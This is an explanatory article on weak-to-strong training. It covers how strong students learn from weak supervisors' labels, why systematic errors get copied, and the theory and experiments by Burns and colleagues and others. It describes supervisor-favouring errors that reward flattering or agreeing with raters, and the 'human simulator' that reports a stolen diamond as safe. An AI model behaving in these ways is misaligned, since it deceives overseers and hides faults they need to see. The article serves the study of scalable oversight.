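# Systematic and Supervisor-Favouring Errors in Weak-to-Strong Training

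## Weak supervisors, strong students and two kinds of error

In weak-to-strong training, a less capable model (the weak supervisor) labels the examples from which a more capable model (the strong student) learns. Some labels are wrong because the supervisor is not very good at the task, but the student often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. How much the student improves on its supervisor depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones. A student can average out random mistakes, but mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with because a capable student can learn the pattern.

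Nobody can yet study directly how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, introduced weak-to-strong training as a stand-in for that problem. Developers mostly steer today's models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. If a future model writes a million lines of code, no rater will be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe or does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one. Earlier work had also trained student models on a teacher's outputs, but the teacher was usually the stronger of the two.

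### The procedure and its two measures

The experiment needs a dataset whose correct answers (the ground truth) are already known. For the language tasks it runs as follows.

1. The researchers split the dataset in half and fine-tune a small model on the first half, using the correct answers. Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a narrower task. The result is the weak supervisor.
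2. The supervisor labels the second half, which it has not seen. These weak labels are probabilities, such as 0.8 for "yes", rather than bare answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large model on the second half with the weak labels and withhold the correct answers. This model is the strong student.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its labels.

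Burns and colleagues ran this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. They covered 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. They expected the strong models to do more than imitate the weak labels because a large pretrained model already has a good internal representation of many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

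The main measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the test items, the student on 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. Then PGR is (78 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 8/20 = 0.4, so the student has recovered two fifths of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor. Because PGR is a ratio, it does not show the size of the gap. A student at 87%, with a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling of 90%, also has a PGR of 0.4, though it gained only two points. In the original experiments, PGR ranged from about 0.5 on language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student, to about 0.1 on chatbot preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that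 a gap between weakly supervised students and students trained on ground truth has persisted in later work.

PGR also doesn't show where the student goes wrong, so Burns and colleagues used student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer. In the earlier example, the supervisor is 70% accurate and the student 78%, so on 100 yes-or-no questions the student gets 22 wrong. If the supervisor also got those 22 wrong, the student has fixed eight of the supervisor's 30 mistakes, copied the rest and added none, and the two agree on 92 questions. If the supervisor got those 22 right, the student has fixed all 30 mistakes and made 22 new ones, and the two agree on only 48. PGR is 0.4 in both cases. If agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have copied some mistakes, because the two cannot share more correct answers than the supervisor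 has. Burns and colleagues therefore also measured agreement separately on the items the supervisor got wrong.

### Three graders

Suppose a school wants to train a model to judge whether an essay argues its case soundly, using pass-or-fail labels from one grader. The intended rule, which the school wants the grader's labels to convey, is "pass the sound essays". A panel of careful examiners could supply the ground truth. Now imagine three different graders, each of whom gets 30% of the essays wrong.

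One grader is careless and sometimes ticks the wrong box. Nothing about an essay predicts when he will do this, so his mistakes are random errors.

Another grader judges short essays perfectly and fails every long one. If 60% of the essays are long and half of the long ones are sound, she wrongly fails 30% of all the essays. Anyone who knows an essay's length and whether it is sound can predict whether her label is wrong, and in which direction. An error rule is a coherent rule that allows such predictions, and a systematic error is a wrong label that such a rule predicts from the input.

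The last grader passes every essay that agrees with his own opinions. If 60% of the essays agree with him and half of those are unsound, he too mislabels 30%, always by passing essays that should fail. His errors are systematic, like the length errors, but they depend on how the essay relates to the person marking it. Supervisor-favouring errors are errors that reward outputs for flattering, agreeing with or persuading the supervisor.

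Supervisor-favouring errors deserve their own name because they are harder for users to notice when a model produces work instead of only judging it. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly with that reward model. If the reward model scores long replies too low, the chatbot's answers become too short, which users will notice. If it scores agreement too highly, the chatbot tells people what they already believe, so the people best placed to object are less likely to do so. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and left out the second stage of training.

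The line between random and systematic errors is less firm than the example of the three graders suggests. Suppose the careless grader is careless only after lunch. His errors now follow a rule, but the time of marking does not appear in the essay, so they are still noise to a model that sees only the text. Training depends on whether an error is simulatable, meaning that this particular student can predict and so reproduce it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this point for a simple class of students, linear learners scored by squared error. For these students, how useful a supervisor is depends on its errors after they have passed through the student's learning process, and the raw errors can be a very poor guide. In the paper's smallest example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but one group's student ends up with an error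 of 3 and the other's with an error of 6. The difference depends only on whether the large errors lie in a direction the student can represent. The theorem does not directly cover fine-tuned language models, which are not linear learners.

### Two rules that fit the labels

The grader who fails long essays follows the rule "pass the essays that are sound and short", which matches all of her labels. The intended rule, "pass the sound essays", matches 70% of them. Ordinary training pushes a student towards whatever rule matches the labels best, so it favours her actual rule over the intended one. The intended rule also matches only 70% of the careless grader's labels, but his slips are unpredictable, so it is still the best available predictor of his labels on new essays.

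Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited training data, a student fitted to the weak labels without any correction should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. But their students went through the data only once or twice for most tasks, and they started from pretrained models that may already have contained something close to the intended rule. A student might settle on the intended rule because it is close to that starting point, even though the supervisor's actual rule fits the labels better. The early evidence was mixed. Students recovered far better from random errors than from errors designed to be easy to copy, yet larger students repeated the ordinary mistakes of small models less often than smaller students did.

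### The human simulator

The concern that a model might learn to imitate its teacher instead of learning its subject is older than the weak-to-strong method. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system controls the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera feed and a plan of action and forecasts what the camera will show. People look at the forecasts and choose plans that seem to end well. But a plan might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a tampered camera, and the forecast footage would still look perfect.

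The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not forecast the footage correctly. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, hoping it also answers truthfully on the hard ones.

Two very different reporters do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only what they could see, and outputs that conclusion. In simple cases the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers. When a plan is clever enough to fool the person, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

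When every training label is correct, the human simulator and the direct translator score equally well, and Christiano and colleagues could not tell which one training would produce. A mistake in the labels favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the direct translator is penalised for giving the true answer. In principle, the labels would therefore have to contain no systematic error. They allow some margin, since a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples to learn to translate should tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000, but that is still a severe demand on human labellers.

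Training can also reward a model for studying its labeller when the labels are correct. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a model trained to produce the human's wording needs a fairly good understanding of how the human thinks.

Christiano and colleagues were looking for training strategies that work even in the worst case, so a plausible failure was enough for them to reject a strategy. Their argument does not predict that training will produce human simulators. They considered label errors the easier half of the problem and saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate them. They regarded the tie under perfect labels as the more fundamental obstacle. Weak-to-strong experiments bear mostly on label errors, the half that Christiano and colleagues set aside,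 because the student's labels contain plenty of mistakes from the start.

### People as the weak supervisor

Human mistakes look more like a grader's dislike of long essays, or fondness for being agreed with, than like careless slips. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article on training AI systems by asking people about their values, starts from the premise that people have various cognitive and ethical biases, which interact differently with different ways of asking a question. Patterned errors also appear in ordinary datasets. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), weak teachers and the data they label often carry biases tied to demographic groups or to how the data was collected, whereas most research on weak-to-strong generalization assumes clean data.

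Capable models are also likely to be good at predicting these mistakes, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Christiano and colleagues observe that a predictor of the world already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. The students in the OpenAI experiments, however, had not been pretrained to predict a smaller model's answers. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main weaknesses of their analogy and warn that it may make today's results look better than they should. They also caution that the pretraining data contained human-level performance on many of the test tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

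The method was meant for tasks where the difference between the two rules would matter a great deal, such as judging whether a statement is true or whether code has a security hole. Suppose that human reviewers consistently overlook one type of hole. A student that has learned the intended rule flags it, while a student that has learned the reviewers' rule misses it. Outside the laboratory there may be no ground truth for computing PGR. If the same reviewers label the test set, the student that shares their blind spot gets the higher score.

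## Theory: why random errors average out and patterned errors need not

A student model trained only to match its labels will learn to mark essays correctly from the careless grader, but it will learn to fail long essays from the grader who dislikes them. A short calculation shows why.

### Random flips and fixed rules

Suppose a student's rule gives the wrong mark on a share R of all essays, judged by the ground truth, and the grader flips each label with probability p. The rule can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the grader is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)R, or the grader has slipped and the rule is right, which has probability p(1 − R). Together:

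disagreement = (1 − p)R + p(1 − R) = p + (1 − 2p)R

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this result to Angluin and Laird, who proposed the random-flip model in 1988. As long as p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so a rule that makes fewer true mistakes also disagrees with fewer of the careless grader's labels, and the intended rule still matches them best. With p = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule that is wrong on 10% of essays disagrees with 34%, and a rule that is wrong on 30% disagrees with 42%.

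Random errors still make learning slower. In this example they shrink the gap between the perfect rule and the rule that is 10% wrong from ten points to four, so a student needs more essays to tell them apart. Diochnos proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2p)² is enough, where p is the flip rate. Raising p from 20% to 45% multiplies that number by 36. At a flip rate of one half, every rule disagrees with half the labels, so no amount of data helps.

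The flip rate p(x) can also vary from essay to essay, because some essays are harder to mark. A student that gets essay x wrong then adds 1 − 2p(x) to its expected disagreements. If p(x) is below one half for every essay, each mistake still increases the expected disagreements, so the perfect rule remains the best match. However, a less accurate rule can now match the labels better than a more accurate but imperfect one.

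The grader who dislikes length breaks this condition. Her label on a long, sound essay is always wrong, so p(x) = 1 and 1 − 2p(x) = −1. A student that marks this essay wrongly has one fewer disagreement with her labels than a student that marks it correctly. On all other essays, p(x) = 0. A student that follows her rule therefore agrees with all her labels, and more labels will only teach the student that rule more exactly.

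Suppose that a student would reach 100% accuracy if trained on correct labels, and that it has unlimited data and is trained only to match the labels it is given. With the careless grader, the student reaches 100% although its supervisor is at 70%, so PGR is (100 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 1. With the grader who fails long essays, the student reaches only 70%, the same as its supervisor, so PGR is (70 − 70)/(100 − 70) = 0.

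Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a case like this for small neural networks. They gave the true function an extra factor that the teacher network cannot represent, and varied its strength. They proved that the student's progress in imitating the teacher does not depend on the factor's strength, while the student's true error rises with it. A developer who watched only how well the student matched the teacher would therefore miss the problem, and a test set with labels from the same source would not reveal it either, as *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns. Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier models in which imperfect teachers scatter around the truth and a student with the right learning rate can beat them. However, their student learns only from the teacher's outputs, whereas a pretrained student may already know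 about the missing factor from its pretraining data.

When the supervisor is a model, its errors are never strictly random, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer whenever it sees the same text. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this rules out the usual noise models, since no outside process corrupts the labels. The errors may still look random to the student if the rule behind them is too complicated for it to learn from the data it has.

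### When an error rule is worth learning

We can measure how complicated a rule is by counting the bits needed to describe it. Under the minimum description length principle, we choose the rule with the shortest description among those that fit the data. When labels are noisy, the standard advice, according to *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (2023), is to balance a rule's training errors against the length of its description. The illustration below, which is not from the literature and uses invented numbers, applies this idea to weak labels.

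Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A student can describe the labels in two ways:

1. It states the intended rule and treats the wrong labels as noise. It must then record which labels depart from the rule. With 20% departures, this costs −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits per example.
2. It states the intended rule together with an error rule that predicts every wrong label. This description is 500 bits longer, but there are no departures left to record.

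With 300 examples, describing the errors as noise takes about 217 bits, less than the 500 bits needed for the error rule. The two descriptions are equally long at 500/0.72, or about 690 examples. With 10,000 examples, describing the errors as noise would take about 7,200 bits, so the error rule is far shorter.

If the errors are random, the student has no error rule to learn and could only memorise where they fall. However large the dataset, that takes 0.72 bits per example, the same as treating the errors as noise.

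The share of wrong labels changes the break-even point less than one might expect:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Cost of treating errors as noise (bits per example) | Examples at which a 500-bit error rule breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | about 570 |
| 20% | 0.72 | about 690 |
| 5% | 0.29 | about 1,750 |
| 1% | 0.08 | about 6,200 |

Cleaning the labels until only 1% are wrong means the student needs about nine times as much data before the error rule is worth learning. If the remaining errors follow a rule, that rule will still be worth learning with enough data.

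The example assumes that the error rule predicts every wrong label. If instead the grader is wrong on 30% of long essays and 10% of short ones, and half the essays are long, the overall error rate is still 20%. But knowing about length now saves only 0.05 bits per example, and the break-even point rises to about 10,700 examples. Learning this rule also does little harm, because an error rule changes the student's answers only where it makes the wrong label more likely than the right one. Here the correct mark is still more likely for both long and short essays, so the student only becomes less confident about long essays.

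The example also assumes that the student finds the shortest description. Fine-tuning does not search through all possible rules and may stop long before it reaches the shortest one.

The 500-bit figure depends on the student as well as the rule. A description length works like a prior probability, since a rule that takes L bits to state has a prior weight of 2^−L. If pretraining gives the student a further 1,000 bits of preference for the intended rule alone, the error rule becomes worthwhile only after 1,500/0.72, or about 2,080 examples. A stronger preference raises the threshold in proportion but does not remove it, because the preference stays fixed while the evidence for the error rule grows with the data.

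Training can also penalise complexity in a way that more data does not weaken. Suppose the student minimises its average loss per example plus a fixed penalty for each bit of its rule. Learning the error rule lowers the average loss by 0.72 and adds 500 bits, however many examples there are. If the penalty is above about 0.0014 per bit, the student never learns the error rule.

The preference can also work in the opposite direction. If the student needs fewer bits to state "what would this grader say?" than "is this essay sound?", it will favour the grader's rule from the start, even if all the training labels are correct. This is the human-simulator problem that Christiano and colleagues described.

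### What the student fails to copy

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved how much a student gains when it cannot fully copy its supervisor. Their labels are numbers, and they measure error as the average squared difference. They use the word misfit for the error that the trained student still has on the weak labels. Under their assumptions:

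student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

For instance, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's true error is at most 3.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the student and none about the supervisor. First, the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a simple function on top of it, chosen from a convex family (one that contains the average of any two of its members, as the family of linear functions does). Second, this family contains the true function. Third, the student has enough data to find the function in the family closest to the supervisor's labels.

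The proof is geometric. It treats each function as a point, with the distance between two points measuring how much the functions differ. The functions the student can represent form a convex region that contains the truth, and the supervisor may lie outside it. Training moves the student to the point of the region nearest the supervisor. At that point, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the supervisor and the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each, which is the inequality above.

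If the errors are simulatable, the supervisor lies inside the region. Training selects the point nearest the supervisor's labels, which is then the supervisor itself. The misfit is therefore zero and the student copies every error, even though the region also contains the truth. Charikar and colleagues compare their result to a superhuman AI that absorbs knowledge from many people and discards each person's flaws. Their theorem supports this comparison only for flaws that the AI cannot represent. A more capable student has a larger region, which is more likely to contain the truth but also the supervisor's mistakes.

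In experiments on synthetic data and three datasets of molecular properties, the students' gains closely followed their misfit. Charikar and colleagues also used the inequality to choose among eight students, each trained by a different weak model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. They picked the student with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit, and that student had the smallest true error. The inequality did not hold exactly, since all eight students' true errors exceeded the limits it set. The chosen student's true error was 1.07, above its limit of 0.90. A second version of the theorem, for students that cannot represent the truth exactly and have limited data, has extra error terms that allow for this.

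The theorem of Charikar and colleagues depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. When they swapped the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore not enough to show that a student has improved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the assumptions about convexity and representing the truth, but guarantees a gain of only the misfit minus a leftover term ε. Neither version guarantees any gain when the misfit is close to zero. Charikar and colleagues' theorem also does not cover yes-or-no labels such as pass and fail.

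### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues deal with categories such as pass and fail. Their theorem covers mistakes that the student could copy only by disagreeing with correct labels on other examples.

In this theory, each input has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. The student should be robust, meaning that it usually gives neighbours the same answer. The data should also have a property called expansion, in which groups of correctly labelled examples have many mislabelled neighbours. If the supervisor mislabels a review but labels most of its paraphrases correctly, a robust student that copies the mistake will also get the paraphrases wrong. The student therefore matches the weak labels better overall if it ignores the mistake.

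For a fully robust student that fits the weak labels reasonably well, the bound within each true class is roughly:

student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α, which must be below one half, is the share of weak labels that are wrong, and c measures expansion. If c is large, the last term shrinks or becomes negative, and the student can be more accurate than its supervisor. If c is zero, the bound only adds the student's disagreement to the supervisor's error rate, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

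Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if the word "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that saw only which words a review contains could put all its weight on these two words, match every weak label and learn nothing else. The student they used was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. To estimate expansion, they generated paraphrases with a model barred from using the two words, then had GPT-4 rewrite sentences to include whichever of the two words gives the correct label.

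The rule mislabelled 11% of the negative reviews it covered and 33% of the positive ones. Measured expansion was 0.85 on the negative reviews, and the student was wrong on at most 4% of them in any of five training runs. On the positive reviews, expansion was 0.50, and in the worst run the student was wrong on 35%, slightly more than its supervisor. The theory had predicted this difference, bounding the student's error at 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones. Lang and colleagues caution that their estimate of expansion is a heuristic and that their experiments are limited in scope.

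Some simulatable errors satisfy these conditions and others do not. The "incredible" rule's label changes when a paraphrase drops the word, so many of the essays it mislabels have correctly labelled neighbours. But when a grader dislikes long essays, nearly all the neighbours of a wrongly failed essay are wrongly failed too, because a paraphrase of a long essay is usually also long. A student can therefore be perfectly robust and still copy the error rule. The theorem may not apply to this grader. If half of the short essays are sound, like half of the long ones, the grader fails 60% of all sound essays, above the limit of one half.

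### Errors the student could copy but does not

A student that can represent its supervisor's mistakes does not always learn them. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, constructed an extreme case in which a weak classifier trains on a few correct labels and its accuracy approaches 50%, the level of random guessing, as the problem grows. The weak classifier then labels a much larger set of examples for a strong classifier. Wu and Sahai required that the strong classifier be able to reproduce the weak one exactly, partly to exclude the easier case of independent random errors. With enough weak labels, the strong classifier's accuracy still approaches 100%.

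Both classifiers in this model are linear, and their features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The weak classifier has learned a little of the true pattern, mixed with errors spread over a very large number of irrelevant features. In the strong classifier's representation, the true pattern is among a small number of features that vary much more than the rest. Its training method finds the smallest weights that fit the labels, which favours these features. As weak labels accumulate, the true pattern builds up, while the errors remain spread thinly over the other features. The strong classifier's accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(s)/π, where s is the ratio of true signal to contamination in what it learned. A ratio of 1 gives 75%, and 10 gives about 97%.

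A student may therefore not copy a simulatable error if the error is faint in its representation and the data is limited. The theorem holds only up to a certain number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor once it has far more labels than features. They also expect imitation if the supervisor's mistakes follow a direction that is moderately prominent in the student's representation. They have proved neither claim. If they are right, an error tied to a feature such as essay length is more likely to be copied than a thousand tiny biases, because a language model probably represents length prominently.

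Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found an upper limit on the number of useful labels in an even simpler setting. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student beats the teacher when the number of teacher labels is within a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns too little of the true pattern, and with too many it reproduces the teacher, including its errors. The width of the range depends on how noisy the teacher's own training labels were and how quickly the features fall off in importance. In some cases there is no upper limit below the number of features, and in others the range splits in two.

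The errors in this model begin as random noise in the labels that the teacher trained on. Once the teacher has fitted that noise, the noise becomes part of a fixed function, so the teacher repeats the same mistakes every time. Random errors in one round of training can therefore become systematic errors in the next.

When the student has more features than the teacher, the amount of the teacher's error it filters out depends on whether labels or student features are scarcer. Adding too many labels removes the benefit if labels are scarcer, but only makes the student's estimates more precise if features are scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study of language model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which additional teacher labels eventually led students to overfit to the teacher. That study supports an upper limit on useful labels in real language models, but it did not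 test the mechanism behind the limit.

### Equal accuracy, different value

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai calculate exactly how much two equally accurate supervisors can differ in their usefulness to a linear student. Training gives this student the function closest to the supervisor's labels among those it can represent. Li and Cai split each supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part that it cannot, which it filters out. The student's error is the inherited part plus the error it would have even with correct labels.

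For example, suppose two supervisors each have a squared error of 5. Four units of the first supervisor's error lie in the part that the student can represent, but only one unit of the second's does. If the floor is 1, the first supervisor's student has an error of 5, the same as its supervisor, while the second's student has an error of 2.

Other analyses of linear models find a similar division. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) concludes that a student copies its teacher on the patterns it learns well and filters out the teacher's noise on minor ones. It also concludes that anything the teacher structurally lacks limits how well the student can do. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes earlier work in which the student inherits the teacher's random variation only along directions that both models represent.

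The usual way to combine several supervisors gives the most weight to those with the smallest errors. Li and Cai show that the student's error above its floor can then be arbitrarily larger than under the best weighting, because this method may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

Comparing supervisors reveals where they differ, but not the errors they all share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are all identical, and only the truth differs. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student's error 1 unit worse than the supervisor's own in one situation and 3 units better in the other. A developer cannot distinguish the two situations even with unlimited unlabelled data, and so needs some correct labels. The number needed depends on how much the candidate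 students differ in ways that unlabelled data leaves open, and it can be far smaller than the number the student would need to learn the task from correct labels alone.

The calculation also assumes that every supervisor's labels go through the same learning process. In one constructed group of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open whether real supervisors behave like this.

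### Which rule a language model finds simpler

All of these results depend on a description of the student. The bit-counting example requires the length of each rule, Charikar and colleagues need the set of functions that the student can represent, and Lang and colleagues need to know which inputs the student treats as similar. Wu and Sahai, like Li and Cai, need to know which patterns are prominent or representable. None of these papers gives a method for working this out in advance for a large pretrained language model and a particular error rule. Liu, Dong and Lei extend the theory to spurious correlations, one kind of patterned error, but do not provide such a method either.

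Lang and colleagues came closest by measuring expansion on real text, but their student was a linear classifier on fixed sentence representations, whereas developers usually fine-tune many or all of a model's weights. Wu and Sahai argue that a linear model is still a reasonable approximation if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, but long training runs may not meet that condition.

In the earlier example, a model's code reviewers overlook one type of security hole. The model's pretraining data probably included both correct explanations of that type of hole and many reviews that overlooked it. The model may therefore be able to represent "this code has a hole" and "a reviewer would report a hole here" almost equally easily. A more capable model is likely to represent both rules more easily, but no theorem described here establishes which rule's difficulty falls faster.

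## Experiments that plant a chosen error rule

Researchers can find out which rule a real language model learns from its labels by planting an error rule in them. They take a dataset with known answers, make some labels wrong according to the rule, train a student on the altered dataset and measure how closely the student follows the rule. A small model's natural mistakes are less useful because nobody knows which rule, if any, produced them.

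A student trained on labels that are 30% wrong will usually do worse than one trained on labels that are 10% wrong, whatever the pattern of errors. To isolate the effect of the pattern, researchers need a rate-matched comparison, which keeps the share of wrong labels fixed and changes only which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues ran two such comparisons, and a more extreme test of imitation, in an appendix to their paper.

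### A supervisor that the student can copy exactly

Burns and colleagues first built a supervisor that the student could certainly imitate. They used SciQ, a set of simple science questions, and the task was to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. They ran each item through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations as a list of numbers (features). They then trained linear probes on these features. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability.

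The supervisor had only the first k features, while the student had those and more. The student could therefore copy the supervisor perfectly by using the same weights on those k features and zero on the rest. The supervisor trained on 10,000 items with correct answers, then labelled the remaining 13,000 with a plain yes or no, and the student trained on those labels.

These students hardly improved on their supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Li and Cai would predict this, since a student inherits the errors it can represent. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited number of labels and a light penalty on large weights.

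Next, they took the correct answers and flipped some at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. Both sets of labels had the same share of errors, so the difference between the students trained on each set came from the pattern of the errors.

They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping varying numbers of the labels from a supervisor that saw 300 features. A student that saw all the features recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. It averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

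This last result shows how PGR can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor is right 75% of the time and the researchers flip a random 10% of its labels, leaving them right 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the student gets back to 75% and the ceiling is 85%, its PGR measured against the flipped labels is (75 − 70)/(85 − 70) = 1/3. The student may have reached this PGR by undoing the random flips, without correcting any of the supervisor's systematic errors.

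Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels while fine-tuning whole language models. The students imitated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

The probe experiment may overstate how readily a language model copies its supervisor. A new probe, unlike a fine-tuned model, has no pretrained weights of its own that might favour the intended rule, so the labels alone determine which rule it learns.

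### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on several of their text datasets. For each dataset they made six sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a weak model. One set came from the weak model. They made each of the other five by flipping as many correct answers as the weak model had got wrong, choosing different ones each time.

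| Label set | Which labels are wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | The ones the weak model gets wrong | Ordinary errors, for comparison |
| Random | A random selection | Pure noise |
| Longest prompts | The longest items, counted in characters | A rule that is easy to learn |
| Shortest prompts | The shortest items | A rule that is easy to learn |
| Ceiling model unsure | The items the ceiling model is least confident about | A pattern that is hard to learn |
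| Ceiling model sure | The items the ceiling model is most confidently right about | An adversarial choice |

Burns and colleagues say they aimed for noise, easy bias, hard bias and adversarial bias, but they do not assign each label set to a type. They explicitly call only the longest-prompt errors easy to fit, so part of the last column is an interpretation.

The length rule is easy to learn because it requires very little beyond the task itself. If 30% of the labels are wrong, they are the labels on the longest 30% of prompts. A student can match every label by working out the true answer and reversing it whenever the prompt exceeds a certain number of characters. Unlike the grader who fails long essays, this rule produces errors in both directions. A student that learned it perfectly would get every long prompt wrong, which is worse than guessing.

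Prompt length may also affect an item's difficulty. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues noticed that longer questions may be easier for small models because they provide more context. Flipping the labels on the shortest prompts as well as the longest helps separate the effect of a simple rule from the effect of long prompts.

The two sets based on the ceiling model differ in how strongly they push the student to give up a correct answer. In ordinary training, a student that gives probability q to the labelled answer has a loss of −log₂ q bits. When the label is wrong, a student that is 55% sure of the right answer has a loss of about 1.2 bits (−log₂ 0.45), and one that is 99% sure has a loss of about 6.6 bits (−log₂ 0.01). A wrong label therefore has a much larger effect on an item that the student finds obvious. The ceiling model is only a guide to what the student finds obvious,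 since it is another copy of the same model trained on correct answers.

The adversarial set resembles a situation that developers could face, though it may look artificial. People might consistently mislabel questions that a much more capable model easily answers correctly, and their labels would then contradict the model where it is most reliable.

Although all six sets were equally accurate, students generalized very differently depending on which set they trained on. How much the methods for improving generalization helped also depended on the pattern of the errors. Burns and colleagues point out that it is very easy to find errors from which students recover well, such as random ones, but that these are very unlike human supervisors' errors.

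They also tracked student-supervisor agreement during training on three of the datasets. When the errors came from a weak model, students often generalized well at first and then began to learn the errors. When the errors followed an easy rule, such as flipping the longest prompts, students started copying them much sooner. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout, because they learned the signal in the labels without learning the mistakes.

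These results suggest stopping training before the student starts copying the errors, but a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop. In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by checking the student against weak labels on a separate validation set. Like any test against labels from the same source, this check cannot detect an error rule that the training and validation labels share.

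### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues also designed a training objective to stop students from copying their supervisors' mistakes. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards the student for making confident predictions of its own, even when they contradict the weak label:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on item x, and f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor gives. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction converted to a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

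The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy whose target is a mixture of the two answers:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.1, so the student's plain answer is 0, or "no". In ordinary training, α is 0 and the target is 0.8, which pushes the student towards "yes". With α = 0.5 the target is 0.4, and with α = 0.75 it is 0.2, so the student keeps its answer of "no". When α is 0.75, the target is always on the student's side of 0.5, even if the supervisor is certain of the opposite answer.

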